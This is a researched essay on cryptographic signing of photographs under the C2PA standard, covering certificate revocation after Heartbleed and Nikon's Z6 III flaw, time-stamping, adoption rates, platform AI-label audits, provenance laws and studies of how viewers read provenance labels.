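On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in encryption software that many websites used. The bug had let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace. Up to 17% of secure web servers were vulnerable. Their administrators should have treated their keys as stolen, obtained new certificates with new keys, and revoked the old certificates.

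In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used the Heartbleed bug as a natural experiment. They collected 628,692 valid certificates belonging to the million most popular domains from roughly weekly internet scans. They also developed a test to identify servers that had once been vulnerable, even if an administrator had since repaired them.

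Three weeks after the announcement, administrators had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87%. When they did replace a certificate, they left the old one valid 60% of the time, so a thief could have kept using the stolen key. Revocations dropped sharply at weekends, which suggests that people were revoking certificates by hand. The certificate authorities don't seem to have caused the delay, since they had updated over 95% of their revocation lists within the previous 24 hours.

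Liu and colleagues studied how certificates are revoked and how browsers respond. They collected about 5.07 million valid certificates from 74 scans between October 2013 and March 2015, and from October 2014 they checked each one's revocation status daily. They also tested 244 certificate configurations on 30 combinations of browser and operating system.

Authorities had revoked 8% of the certificates, probably more than usual because of Heartbleed. But no mobile browser checked for revocation, and every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a site's certificate when it couldn't obtain the certificate's revocation status. According to Liu and colleagues, administrators argued that they needn't revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked, while browser makers argued that they needn't check because administrators rarely revoked.

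### What the web does now

Authorities are now abandoning OCSP. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, dropped it on 7 May 2025, according to *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025), a notice from the hosting company WordPress VIP. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* explains that queries reveal who is visiting which website, and that even an authority that keeps no record of them could be legally compelled to start. Running the service also took considerable resources. Google's authority planned to drop OCSP too, but postponed the change to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

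In 2025, certificate authorities and browser makers agreed through their joint CA/Browser Forum to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Renewing certificates that often is practical only with software, which also removes the human delay that Zhang and colleagues measured.

When the authority itself is the problem, browser makers can take it off the trust list, but then every site that still uses its certificates stops working. DigiNotar was small enough for them to remove within days. Symantec was one of the largest authorities on the web. Google's Chrome engineers proposed withdrawing trust from Symantec in March 2017, after it had issued certificates improperly. Site owners needed time to replace their certificates, so Chrome didn't reject the last of the old ones until October 2018, 19 months later.

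In 2024 Google tried a less disruptive method on another authority, Entrust. Chrome continued to accept Entrust certificates that public logs had recorded by 11 November 2024, and rejected those logged later. This worked because the date came from the logs, so Entrust could not have evaded the rule by backdating a new certificate.

### A photograph keeps its old signature

A website presents its current certificate at every visit, so if its key leaks, the owner can replace the key and the certificate, and nobody needs the old signatures again. A photograph keeps the signature it received when it was taken. If the photographer at Minab had used a signing camera, a court might need to check the photograph's signature in ten years, long after the certificate had expired.

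Short certificate lifetimes don't limit the use of a stolen key unless the validator can establish when the camera signed. Otherwise a thief can sign a new picture after the certificate has expired and claim that it was signed before. The validator therefore needs a trusted time-stamp from an independent authority. C2PA has trust lists for time-stamp authorities as well as for signers. In May, Canon began to introduce a system for news organisations that includes trusted time-stamps for pictures from two of its cameras (Canon, 2026).

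Suppose someone copies a camera model's signing key on 1 June. The manufacturer discovers this on 20 June, works out when it happened, and revokes the certificate with effect from 1 June.

| Picture | Independent time-stamp | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine, signed on 10 May | 10 May | Remains valid |
| Genuine, signed on 10 May | None | Indistinguishable from a backdated forgery |
| Genuine, signed on 10 June | 10 June | Rejected, although genuine |
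| Forged on 15 June with a false date of 10 May | None, or 15 June at the earliest | Rejected, if the validator requires a time-stamp from before 1 June |

C2PA's security guidance allows a revocation to apply from a particular time, so manifests with earlier time-stamps stay valid. Pictures taken before that time but without a time-stamp are harder to handle. If validators reject them, photographers lose evidence because of someone else's failure, but if validators accept them, a forger can escape the revocation by claiming an early date.

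The time-stamp has to come from someone other than the compromised party. A camera's own record of the time can't be trusted if the thief controls its clock as well as its key. The time-stamp doesn't have to be made at the moment of capture. C2PA describes a time-stamp manifest, which shows that a file existed at a trusted time, and a newsroom could create one on the day a picture arrives. Even without one, a newspaper that printed the picture on 11 May could show that it existed before the theft.

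The example assumes that the manufacturer can date the theft, but often nobody can. The Heartbleed bug had been in released software for two years before the public learned of it, and administrators couldn't tell whether anyone had taken their keys. If the camera maker could say only that its key was safe until 15 April, it would have to reject all the May pictures, including those with valid time-stamps.

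### The Nikon Z6 III

A firmware update on 27 August 2025 made Nikon's Z6 III camera the first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which signs pictures under the C2PA standard. Nikon intended the service mainly for media organisations and for creators who need a high level of trustworthiness.

The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw that let him obtain a valid signature for a picture taken with a camera that had no certificate. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after the release, and suspended the service. Over the following weeks, Horshack also got his Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

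The suspension prevented new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that a camera lost its certificate only when its owner synchronised it with Nikon's cloud service. A forger could therefore have kept the certificate by not synchronising the camera.

In mid-September Nikon emailed the service's registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their pictures "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their credentials, as Horshack did. Time-stamps would probably not have preserved those credentials, because the flaw seems to have been there from the first day.

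Even then, the revocation had little effect, because the available validators didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When someone turned the check on, Horshack's pictures failed, as they should have. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make checking the default. In his view, Nikon had done everything it could to address the flaw quickly.

Accounts differ on when Nikon revoked the certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues say November 2025. Nikon's email gave no date, but PetaPixel's report of the failed checks shows that Nikon had revoked at least Horshack's certificate by 22 September. Golaszewski and colleagues also describe a test "over six months later" in a text dated 23 April 2026, which fits a September revocation but not a November one. Nikon may have revoked other certificates later.

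In that test, Adobe's validator reported that the AI picture's signature was valid and a second validator, Verifieddit, reported that it was invalid, but neither reported the revocation.

Nikon's authenticity service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). The Z6III's October update fixed exposure and autofocus faults, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) doesn't include the authenticity service.

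### Five goals for C2PA

The validators were following C2PA's rules, which make revocation checks optional. Golaszewski and colleagues examined those rules in version 2.2 of the standard, along with several validators, the conformance programme and the signing system of the Pixel 10. They also carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's protocols, describing them mathematically to work out whether an attacker could leave the camera and the validator with conflicting information about the same picture.

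They identified two security goals that C2PA claims to meet, and added three that they consider essential:

| Goal | Claimed by C2PA? | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validators detect changes to the signed statements | Yes | They may accept a stolen key after its owner has revoked the certificate |
| Validators detect changes to the protected parts of the file | Yes | The same |
| Camera and validator agree on the time-stamp | No | Someone can replace the time-stamp |
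| Validators agree with one another | No | Conforming products contradict each other |
| Validators detect a change anywhere in the file | No | The signature doesn't cover some parts |

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA meets none of the five goals, which is harsher than some of their own findings. In February 2026, they wrote that C2PA did make its provenance statements tamper-evident, and their formal models showed that cameras and validators agree on those statements. The signatures work as long as the keys are safe. The first two goals fail because a validator may never learn that a key is no longer safe, so fixing revocation would make their criticism much weaker.

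C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. Where a validator does check, C2PA permits only OCSP and forbids revocation lists. Web authorities are giving up OCSP, partly because it harms privacy. The harm could be worse for photographs, because the Pixel 10 uses a separate certificate for each picture, so a query would reveal to the authority which picture someone was checking. A validator that downloads a whole list doesn't reveal which entry it needs. Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to require revocation checks and point out that lists offer much better privacy than OCSP.

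That advice seems right, and C2PA could probably follow it with little inconvenience to users. A validator has less reason than a browser to proceed without an answer. People can wait a second or two for a verdict on a disputed photograph, and whoever forged it can seldom block the connection between the validator and the authority. When the check fails, the validator could also report the certificate's status as unknown, which is more useful than calling the signature valid.

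The time-stamp problem matters in the case of the 1 June theft because replacing a time-stamp can discredit a genuine picture. An honest time-stamp authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement should usually make a picture seem newer, not older. If someone gave the picture from 10 May a time-stamp from July, a validator that applied the revocation correctly would reject it. The researchers suggest placing signed time evidence among the statements in the manifest, where nobody could replace it unnoticed.

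The signature leaves out some parts of a file partly for privacy, so that a photographer can delete a location after signing. Golaszewski and colleagues would allow such deletions through additional signatures, which would let validators detect a false location.

Validators contradict each other for several reasons. For example, manifests don't state which version of the standard they follow, and validators may ignore badly formed fields. Some validators disagreed about whether AI had made a picture. Each side in a dispute could then cite the validator that supported it.

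Some signed files also stopped validating without any attack. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. The researchers blame such failures partly on expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so credentials that fail within a year aren't suitable for those records.

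C2PA doesn't seem to have published a direct reply, and revocation checks were still optional in version 2.4 of the standard.

### Revoking one photograph or one sensor

Apple's revocation system can withdraw trust from a single reference image or from every reference image that one sensor produced. If someone compromises one iPhone, Apple can therefore reject that phone's pictures without affecting anyone else's. Nikon's remedy, by contrast, invalidated the credentials of every user of the service.

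Apple also has more control than Nikon after a compromise, because an iPhone has to send each digital negative to Apple's servers for the final signature. Apple should therefore be able to refuse to sign further pictures from a compromised sensor, whereas a Z6 III with a certificate could go on signing without contacting Nikon. For pictures that already have the final signature, the reader's software still needs to receive notice of the revocation, as it does under C2PA.

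Apple's two time limits would make a cut-off date easier to apply. If the later limit is 31 May, the photographer took the picture before a failure on 1 June. If the phone was offline and the limits are 30 May and 2 June, nobody can tell from the time-stamps whether the photographer took the picture before or after the failure.

Apple's system is most vulnerable at its central signing key. Apple signs all reference images with this key, so a thief who had it could sign fakes that no sensor had produced, and revoking individual sensors wouldn't stop them. Apple would have to replace the key and find some way to separate older pictures from forgeries. One way would be to recheck the sensors' own signatures, but that requires the negatives, which phones normally erase after 30 days.

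### When the algorithm fails

A signature can also become untrustworthy without anyone stealing a key. Many signatures relied on the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 until researchers found ways to create two different files with the same hash. In 2008 a team used this weakness in MD5 to make a false authority certificate that browsers accepted. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could also break the most widely used signature algorithms, including RSA. In 2024 NIST published standards for signatures designed to resist such computers, including the ML-DSA algorithm that Apple uses alongside RSA.

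A website can replace a weak signature algorithm with another one. A camera maker can do the same for new pictures, but old pictures keep their old signatures. Someone who breaks an algorithm can forge signatures for every key that uses it, and the time-stamp authorities may have used the same algorithm. If they did, a forger could produce a new picture with a valid signature and a time-stamp from 2025.

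An archive can protect its pictures by obtaining a new time-stamp before anyone breaks the old algorithm. The new time-stamp uses a stronger algorithm and covers the file, the original signature and the old time-stamp. Suppose the archive does this in 2027 and someone breaks the old algorithm in 2032. A court in 2035 can still rely on the new time-stamp, which shows that the signature existed in 2027, when nobody could have forged it. The archive has to repeat the process whenever an algorithm begins to look weak.

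This doesn't need help from the camera or its manufacturer, but it does need the complete signed file, so it doesn't work for a picture that survives only as a copy without its manifest. Dates are a problem here too, as they are with a stolen key. If a government had secretly broken the algorithm in 2026, the time-stamp from 2027 would prove much less than the court believed.

### Testing a withdrawal

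Supporters of signing could run a test to show that revocation works. C2PA could revoke a test certificate without warning, and researchers could measure how long each validator and platform kept accepting its signatures, much as Liu and colleagues tested browsers. Adobe's validator was still accepting signatures from the Nikon certificate more than six months after it was revoked. If most validators stopped within a day or two, that would be a good answer to the critics, because a forger who had compromised a camera would have little time to use it.

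The test would not show how many genuine pictures would lose their credentials in a real revocation. To estimate that, researchers would need to know what share of signed pictures have an independent time-stamp and how long manufacturers usually take to discover a compromise. A picture signed before the compromise but without a time-stamp could lose its credentials even if every validator worked perfectly.

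## Will enough genuine records be signed?

A photographer whose camera signs pictures has better evidence from the first day, whatever other photographers do. Some supporters of signing also expect that once most cameras sign, people will doubt any unsigned picture, and forgers who can't get a signature will stand out. That works only if nearly everyone else signs too.

Susser and colleagues note that anyone can remove signed metadata from a file before posting it, so a platform can discourage removal only by treating missing metadata as suspicious. This would be fair only if cameras and programs attached metadata to everything, genuine and synthetic, and the services that pass files along preserved it, which Susser and colleagues consider a lot to assume. Young and colleagues accept that some genuine media will lack secure provenance, and want the industry to work on displays and public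 education so that people don't discredit such media.

### How unsigned pictures lose credibility

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 images are circulating, that 100 of them are fake, and that no fake has a signature.

| Genuine images signed | Unsigned genuine images | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned image is fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
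| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

If a share f of all images is fake and cameras sign a share s of the genuine ones, then

chance that an unsigned image is fake = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s))

The chance that an unsigned image is fake rises most when nearly all genuine images are already signed. If 10% of images are fake, signing the first half of the genuine ones raises that chance by 8 percentage points, while going from 90% to 99% raises it by 39. An unsigned image is more likely to be fake than genuine only once cameras sign more than 89% of the genuine ones. If 1% of images are fake, that threshold is about 99%.

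The signatures also have to reach the viewer. If cameras sign 90% of genuine images but platforms discard half of the manifests and nobody recovers them, only 45% of genuine images arrive with a signature. The probability that an unsigned image is fake then falls from 53% to 17%.

A worldwide average can also mislead when signing rates differ between regions. Suppose 10% of pictures are fake everywhere, and cameras sign 90% of genuine pictures worldwide but only 5% of those from one poor region. An unsigned picture from that region has about a 10% chance of being fake, almost the same as if nobody signed anything. The worldwide figure for an unsigned picture is 53%, and someone who applied it to a photograph like the one from Minab would doubt the photograph because few people there own phones that sign pictures.

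The figure falls again when AI companies mark their output. If cameras sign 90% of the genuine images and generators mark 75 of the 100 fakes, 90 genuine images and 25 fakes remain unmarked, so an unmarked image has a 22% chance of being fake. The more fakes generators mark, the less suspicious a missing camera signature becomes. But the 22% is an average, and the 25 remaining fakes probably include most of those made to deceive.

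Signed fakes have little effect on how to read unsigned images, but they can make signatures unreliable. Suppose forgers get signatures for 10 of the 100 fakes. If cameras sign 90% of the genuine images, 820 images are signed and about 1% of them are fake. If cameras sign only 5% of the genuine images, 55 are signed and 18% of them are fake. A signed image would then deserve more suspicion than an unsigned one, because only 9.5% of unsigned images would be fake. Signing is thus most vulnerable in its early years, when a few fakes can make up a large share of the signed images.

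### How the web became encrypted

The spread of encrypted web connections shows that coverage can grow from a minority to nearly everything, and roughly how long that takes. Netscape introduced them in the mid-1990s. Website owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it, and many encrypted only the pages that handled passwords or payments. Google's figures show that Chrome users loaded only 30% to 45% of pages over encrypted connections in 2015, two decades later, but 95% to 99% by about 2020. Let's Encrypt, which measures the share among Firefox users, reports a rise from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020.

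Several things changed within a few years:

- In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance gave large internet companies a reason to encrypt everything.
- In August 2014 Google began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results.
- In December 2015 Let's Encrypt opened to the public, with free certificates that software could request, install and renew.
- In January 2017 Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

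These overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Free automated certificates were probably necessary, because a warning would have been hard to justify if site owners had to spend money and effort to avoid it. They also let hosting companies turn on encryption for their customers. WordPress.com, for example, did this in April 2016 for all the custom domains it hosted, without the owners having to do anything.

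Google waited until a missing certificate was unusual before introducing the general warning. When it announced the warning in February 2018, over 68% of Chrome traffic on Windows and Android was already encrypted.

Photography has no close equivalent to that pressure. Google controlled both a dominant browser and a dominant search engine, so site owners who ignored encryption risked losing visitors. Social platforms could put similar pressure on photographers, but the platforms have less to gain and photographers would find it harder to comply. A site owner can quickly add a certificate to an old website, while a photographer with an old phone may have to buy another one. Pictures that weren't signed at the moment of capture can't be given that signature later.

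### Why few people sign their email

Sound cryptography for signing email existed before most people had email. PGP, a program for signing and encrypting messages, appeared in 1991, and major mail programs have long supported a certificate-based standard called S/MIME. Yet hardly anyone uses either. In 2022, Stransky and colleagues published a study of 81 million emails from a German university, covering 27 years. Only 5.5% of the university's 37,089 users had ever used PGP or S/MIME. Users had signed 2.8% of the emails and encrypted 0.06%.

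Part of the problem was that the software was hard to use. In 1999 Whitten and Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP, and only a third succeeded. Each user also had to obtain a key or certificate, renew it, and copy it to every device. Stransky and colleagues found that people who used several mail programs signed less.

The other problem was that senders lost nothing by not signing, and better software would not have solved it. Recipients didn't expect a signature, so an unsigned message looked normal, and few senders had a reason to make the effort. Photographers are in much the same position today.

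A different kind of email signature did spread. Under a standard called DKIM, the sender's mail server signs each message on behalf of its domain, such as a bank's, and the recipient's server checks the signature. Since February 2024, Gmail has required DKIM signatures from anyone who sends its users more than 5,000 messages a day. The writer does nothing and usually doesn't know the message is signed. A DKIM signature proves less than a personal one, because it identifies only the domain and not the writer. It has still done more against forged senders, because most messages carry one, while only 3% carry a personal signature.

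Web encryption and DKIM both spread because a few companies could turn them on for everyone else. If the same is true of signing photographs, how many are signed will depend on whether phones sign them by default, and hardly at all on how many photographers can be persuaded to do it.

### Which cameras sign in late 2026

Only one of the major systems signs by default:

| Maker | Who can sign | What the photographer has to do |
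| --- | --- | --- |
| Google (Pixel 10) | Any owner | Nothing |
| Apple (iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max) | Owners outside China and the European Union | Select Reference mode before taking the picture |
| Leica | Owners of several models | Buy one of those models |
| Sony | Owners of ten models | Buy a licence |
| Canon | News organisations | Work for one that uses the system |
| Nikon | Nobody, since the 2025 suspension | – |
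| Fujifilm and Panasonic | Nobody yet | – |

Google sells only a small share of the world's phones, though. Apple sells far more, but its feature is optional, and Notebookcheck reports that it was off by default in a test version of iOS 27.

Professionals can easily afford Sony's price, but it is high for anyone else. According to Stout, the $24.99 annual licence includes one free Camera Verify credit a month, and 100 credits a month cost another $19.99 monthly. A photographer who buys both would pay about $265 a year. Stout also reports that Fujifilm and Panasonic have backed the C2PA standard but haven't released a product that supports it.

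The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, runs a crawler that fetches images from websites and checks them for credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had them in July 2026. The share was 0.09% in May.

None of the 15 signatures came from a camera maker. OpenAI had signed six of the images, Adobe three and the design company Canva two, and the other four were on IPTC's own site. The three Adobe files could still contain an earlier manifest from a camera. Even so, a manifest on the open web was more likely to identify an AI company than a camera. Two of the 15 failed validation. One had an expired certificate, and the other had been changed after signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network recompresses images.

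The sample is small and covers websites, not social media. It also can't show how many photographers sign their images, since a publisher may remove the manifest. But on IPTC's figures, a reader who distrusted every image without a manifest would distrust 99.8% of the images in the sample.

### What platforms show

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, carried out the first large audit of AI labels on social platforms in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such material. The platforms correctly labelled 169 posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

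In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 new files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, and was the only one of the five that hadn't improved.

IPTC (2026) found that many of the failures came from incompatible metadata. Meta's image generator uses an ordinary, unsigned metadata field to mark pictures as AI-made, and Instagram seems to read that field but not C2PA manifests. LinkedIn does the reverse. Pinterest reads both, but it recognised OpenAI's manifests and missed Google's, which use a different version of the standard. All of OpenAI's test files got the correct label on LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube.

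Both audits used only AI-generated material, so they are indirect evidence about photographs. A missing label can mean the platform removed the manifest, couldn't read it, or read it but didn't show a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data for internal purposes without displaying it. Still, a platform that doesn't read C2PA manifests on AI images is unlikely to read them on photographs, so Instagram users probably wouldn't learn that a Pixel 10 had signed a picture.

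Some software does show it. Google says its Photos app describes a default Pixel 10 picture as "Media captured with a camera". Viewers see this only if they open the picture's "About" panel, and few are likely to do that unless they already have doubts.

### What the law requires

Governments have mostly legislated about synthetic material:

| Rule | Applies to | State in December 2026 | What it marks |
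| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, generators | Makers of public AI generators | In force | Synthetic |
| California, platforms | Large platforms | From 1 January 2027 | Both |
| California, capture devices | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | From 1 January 2028 | Genuine |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI | In force, also for older systems since 2 December | Synthetic |
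| China, labelling measures | AI services and platforms | In force since 1 September 2025 | Synthetic |

California's rules for generators took effect in August 2026, and the state amended them on 30 September with immediate effect. The amending law, SB 1000 (reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters, 2026), removed an exemption for generators with up to a million monthly users. Providers must mark images, video and audio with a hidden disclosure that names the provider and the system, and must offer a free tool that reads it. They no longer have to offer users a visible label. Each violation costs $5,000 a day.

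Early compliance was poor. In August, Indicator and WITNESS looked at 13 large AI companies and found that seven had no public detection tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that correctly identified all the images from the company's own generator.

The duties for platforms and cameras, which the California Legislature added in 2025, matter more for genuine records. Under a further amendment, AB 2713, which CalMatters (2026) also reproduces, platforms must detect provenance data and tell users whether it identifies a file as AI-generated or as captured by a device. They must also let users inspect the data, and may not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. The law covers social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. To comply, they will have to show a camera's signature as well as an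 AI company's, which most of them have never done consistently.

From 2028, manufacturers must by default embed a hidden disclosure in recordings that gives the manufacturer, device and time, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.3.3* (2025). The required details don't include a signature, and cameras have stored the same details in unsigned metadata for decades. Manufacturers must follow widely adopted specifications as far as is technically feasible, so the rule's effect on how many recordings are signed depends on whether regulators take that to mean C2PA or accept metadata that anyone can edit.

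The duty also covers only devices that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California from that date. If every new phone from January 2028 signed by default and people replaced a quarter of all phones each year, signing phones would pass 89% of those in use in about July 2031. This estimate is optimistic because users can turn the disclosure off and manufacturers may sell phones with different software outside California. But other states are following. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that Utah's requirements for capture devices also start in 2028 and that Washington's provenance law takes effect in February 2027.

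The European Union does not require cameras to sign what they record, but its AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. This rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the amendment extended no other deadline in the transparency rules.

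In June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply. According to a summary by another law firm, Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), signatories must generally use both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark, because the Commission found that no single technique was sufficient. They must also make their watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

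China's measures require AI services to put visible labels on content that might mislead the public and hidden labels in the metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn viewers when they find one. If a platform finds no label but its own checks suggest the file is AI-generated, it must mark the file as suspected synthetic content. If those checks are wrong, a genuine photograph can get an official warning, and the photographer may have no signature to contest it with.

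The rules about synthetic material may nevertheless help camera signing. A platform that can read OpenAI's manifests has already done much of the work needed to read Leica's. But as more AI images carry signed metadata, the number of files with a manifest will rise even if no more cameras sign their files, so anyone who measures coverage will have to count camera signatures separately.

### Figures that would settle the dispute

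Browser makers could follow the growth of encryption because every page load either used it or didn't. Nobody publishes a comparable series for photographs. Three shares would be enough to replace the invented figures above:

| Share | How to measure it |
| --- | --- |
| New genuine photographs that a camera signed, by country | Platforms count camera manifests in uploads before processing them, and check a sample of unsigned uploads by hand |
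| Signed photographs whose signature a viewer can still check | Auditors post camera-signed pictures, as Indicator did with AI images |
| Fakes with a valid camera signature | Fact-checkers test fakes that they have exposed by other means |

California's large platforms must detect provenance data from January, so they will soon be able to make the first count of records that carry it. AB 2713 doesn't require them to publish the totals.

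Multiplying the first two shares gives the coverage that viewers experience. If coverage is still below half a few years after the 2028 duty begins, and about a tenth of images are fake, a missing signature will raise the chance that an image is fake from 10% to 18% at most. Signing would then remain useful mainly to those who do it. If coverage passes 90% both in the countries where people buy expensive phones and in those that disputed pictures come from, a missing signature will be a good reason for doubt. Either way, a signature will count as evidence only if the third share stays well below the coverage.

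## What viewers conclude and what signing costs photographers

Supporters and critics of signing assume that viewers will notice a camera's signature, understand it, and draw a conclusion when it is missing. Browser makers once made a similar assumption about the symbols they showed for website certificates.

### What happened to the padlock

Browsers used to show a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. It meant only that nobody between the browser and the site could read or alter the data, but many people thought the site was trustworthy. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood the symbol correctly. By then nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, used encryption too. Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon in September 2023.

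For extended-validation certificates, the certificate authority also checked the applicant's legal identity, and browsers displayed the company's name next to the address, often in green. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, which is also the name of a large payments company. He got a valid certificate in that name, and all the information in it was accurate.

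Most people seem to have ignored the name. In 2019 Thompson and colleagues at Google published a large field experiment in which Chrome hid the name from some users, and most measures of their behaviour stayed the same. The researchers also tried 14 ways of displaying names and addresses in browsers, and none significantly changed people's understanding. Chrome and Firefox moved the company name into a menu that autumn.

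A camera badge could fail because viewers take it as proof that the caption is true, or because they don't notice it. If they don't notice it, signing wouldn't help photographers, but not signing wouldn't hurt them either.

### Experiments with displays of a picture's history

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) tested a C2PA-based display on 595 people in the United States and Britain. The research team included employees of Adobe and the BBC. Participants looked at nine posts in a mock Twitter feed and rated, on five-point scales, how much they trusted each picture or video and how far they agreed with a claim about it. They then saw the same feed with an icon on each post that opened the file's history, and rated everything again.

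The display worked well against doctored pictures. When the history showed that someone had combined several images, trust fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points and agreement with the false claim by 0.82 to 0.92.

Showing histories did little to help honest posts and could hurt them a lot. About half of the participants saw only complete, valid histories. The rest also saw some marked "incomplete", meaning someone had edited the file in a program that didn't record the change, and some marked "invalid", meaning someone had tampered with the history.

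| History shown on an honest post | Change in trust | Change in agreement with the true claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In order, as on every other post | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| In order, but faulty on some other posts | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 |

An honest post with an invalid history thus lost more trust than a doctored picture whose history exposed the editing. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of a file's history with the credibility of the picture. They deliberately did not explain the terms to participants, since a platform might not explain them either. The result for incomplete histories comes from a single honest news article, but a comparison between participants who saw different versions of the article showed a similar drop in trust, of 0.48 points.

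Signatures can fail for innocent reasons, as IPTC's sample showed. If viewers react as they did in the experiment, a photographer whose signature breaks before the photo reaches them could be worse off than one who never signed.

More recent results are more favorable to signing. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports a study in which 6,114 people, reflecting the audiences of six major news outlets in the United States, Britain and Norway, saw previews of six news articles with images. Provenance labels made the images seem more transparent and credible, and increased trust in the outlet. But in the BBC's own tests, the effect on BBC News online was "primarily neutral", with some indication of more trust, according to Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*.

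More trust is an improvement only if the pictures deserve it. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, trust in unaltered lifestyle pictures rose by 0.22 points, but people's beliefs about them moved no closer to the truth on average. Viewers read too much into a signature, and Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material and public statements by C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers.

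### How AI labels affect unlabelled pictures

Researchers have tested labels on synthetic images more thoroughly. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein et al., 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 in which 7,579 Americans each saw one misleading AI-generated image. Warning labels reduced belief in the image's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. With a shift of 0.21, about 58% of viewers who saw no label would believe the claim more strongly than the average viewer who saw one. The label "AI-Generated" had a smaller effect (0.14) than "Manipulated" (0.27). But since every claim was false, a label that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful.

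*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) also included true claims and real photographs. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 posts each. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group.

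| Post | Effect of labels on how often people judged the claim correctly |
| --- | --- |
| AI image, false claim | Higher: 85% when the image had a label, 82% when it didn't |
| AI image, true claim | Lower |
| Photograph, false claim | Lower |
| Photograph, true claim | No significant change |

People treated the label as a verdict on the claim. They doubted true stories with AI illustrations and were more easily fooled by real photographs with false captions. To measure how well people could tell true claims from false ones overall, the researchers used a standard score from psychology:

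d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations. The score averaged 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Someone with no leaning towards either answer would therefore be right 59% of the time without labels and 58% with them. The labels did slight harm overall in a set of posts where half of the claims were true, but they would do better in a feed with more AI-generated falsehoods.

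In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan separately measured how AI labels affect unlabelled images. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI images. Two thirds of the participants saw labels on three of those six. The labelled images seemed about 0.27 standard deviations less authentic, and the unlabelled ones 0.057 standard deviations more authentic. The increase was clear for genuine photographs but not for unlabelled AI images, although the study was too small to establish that the two increases differed. AI labels may therefore help honest photographers slightly, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no significant gain for true claims with photographs.

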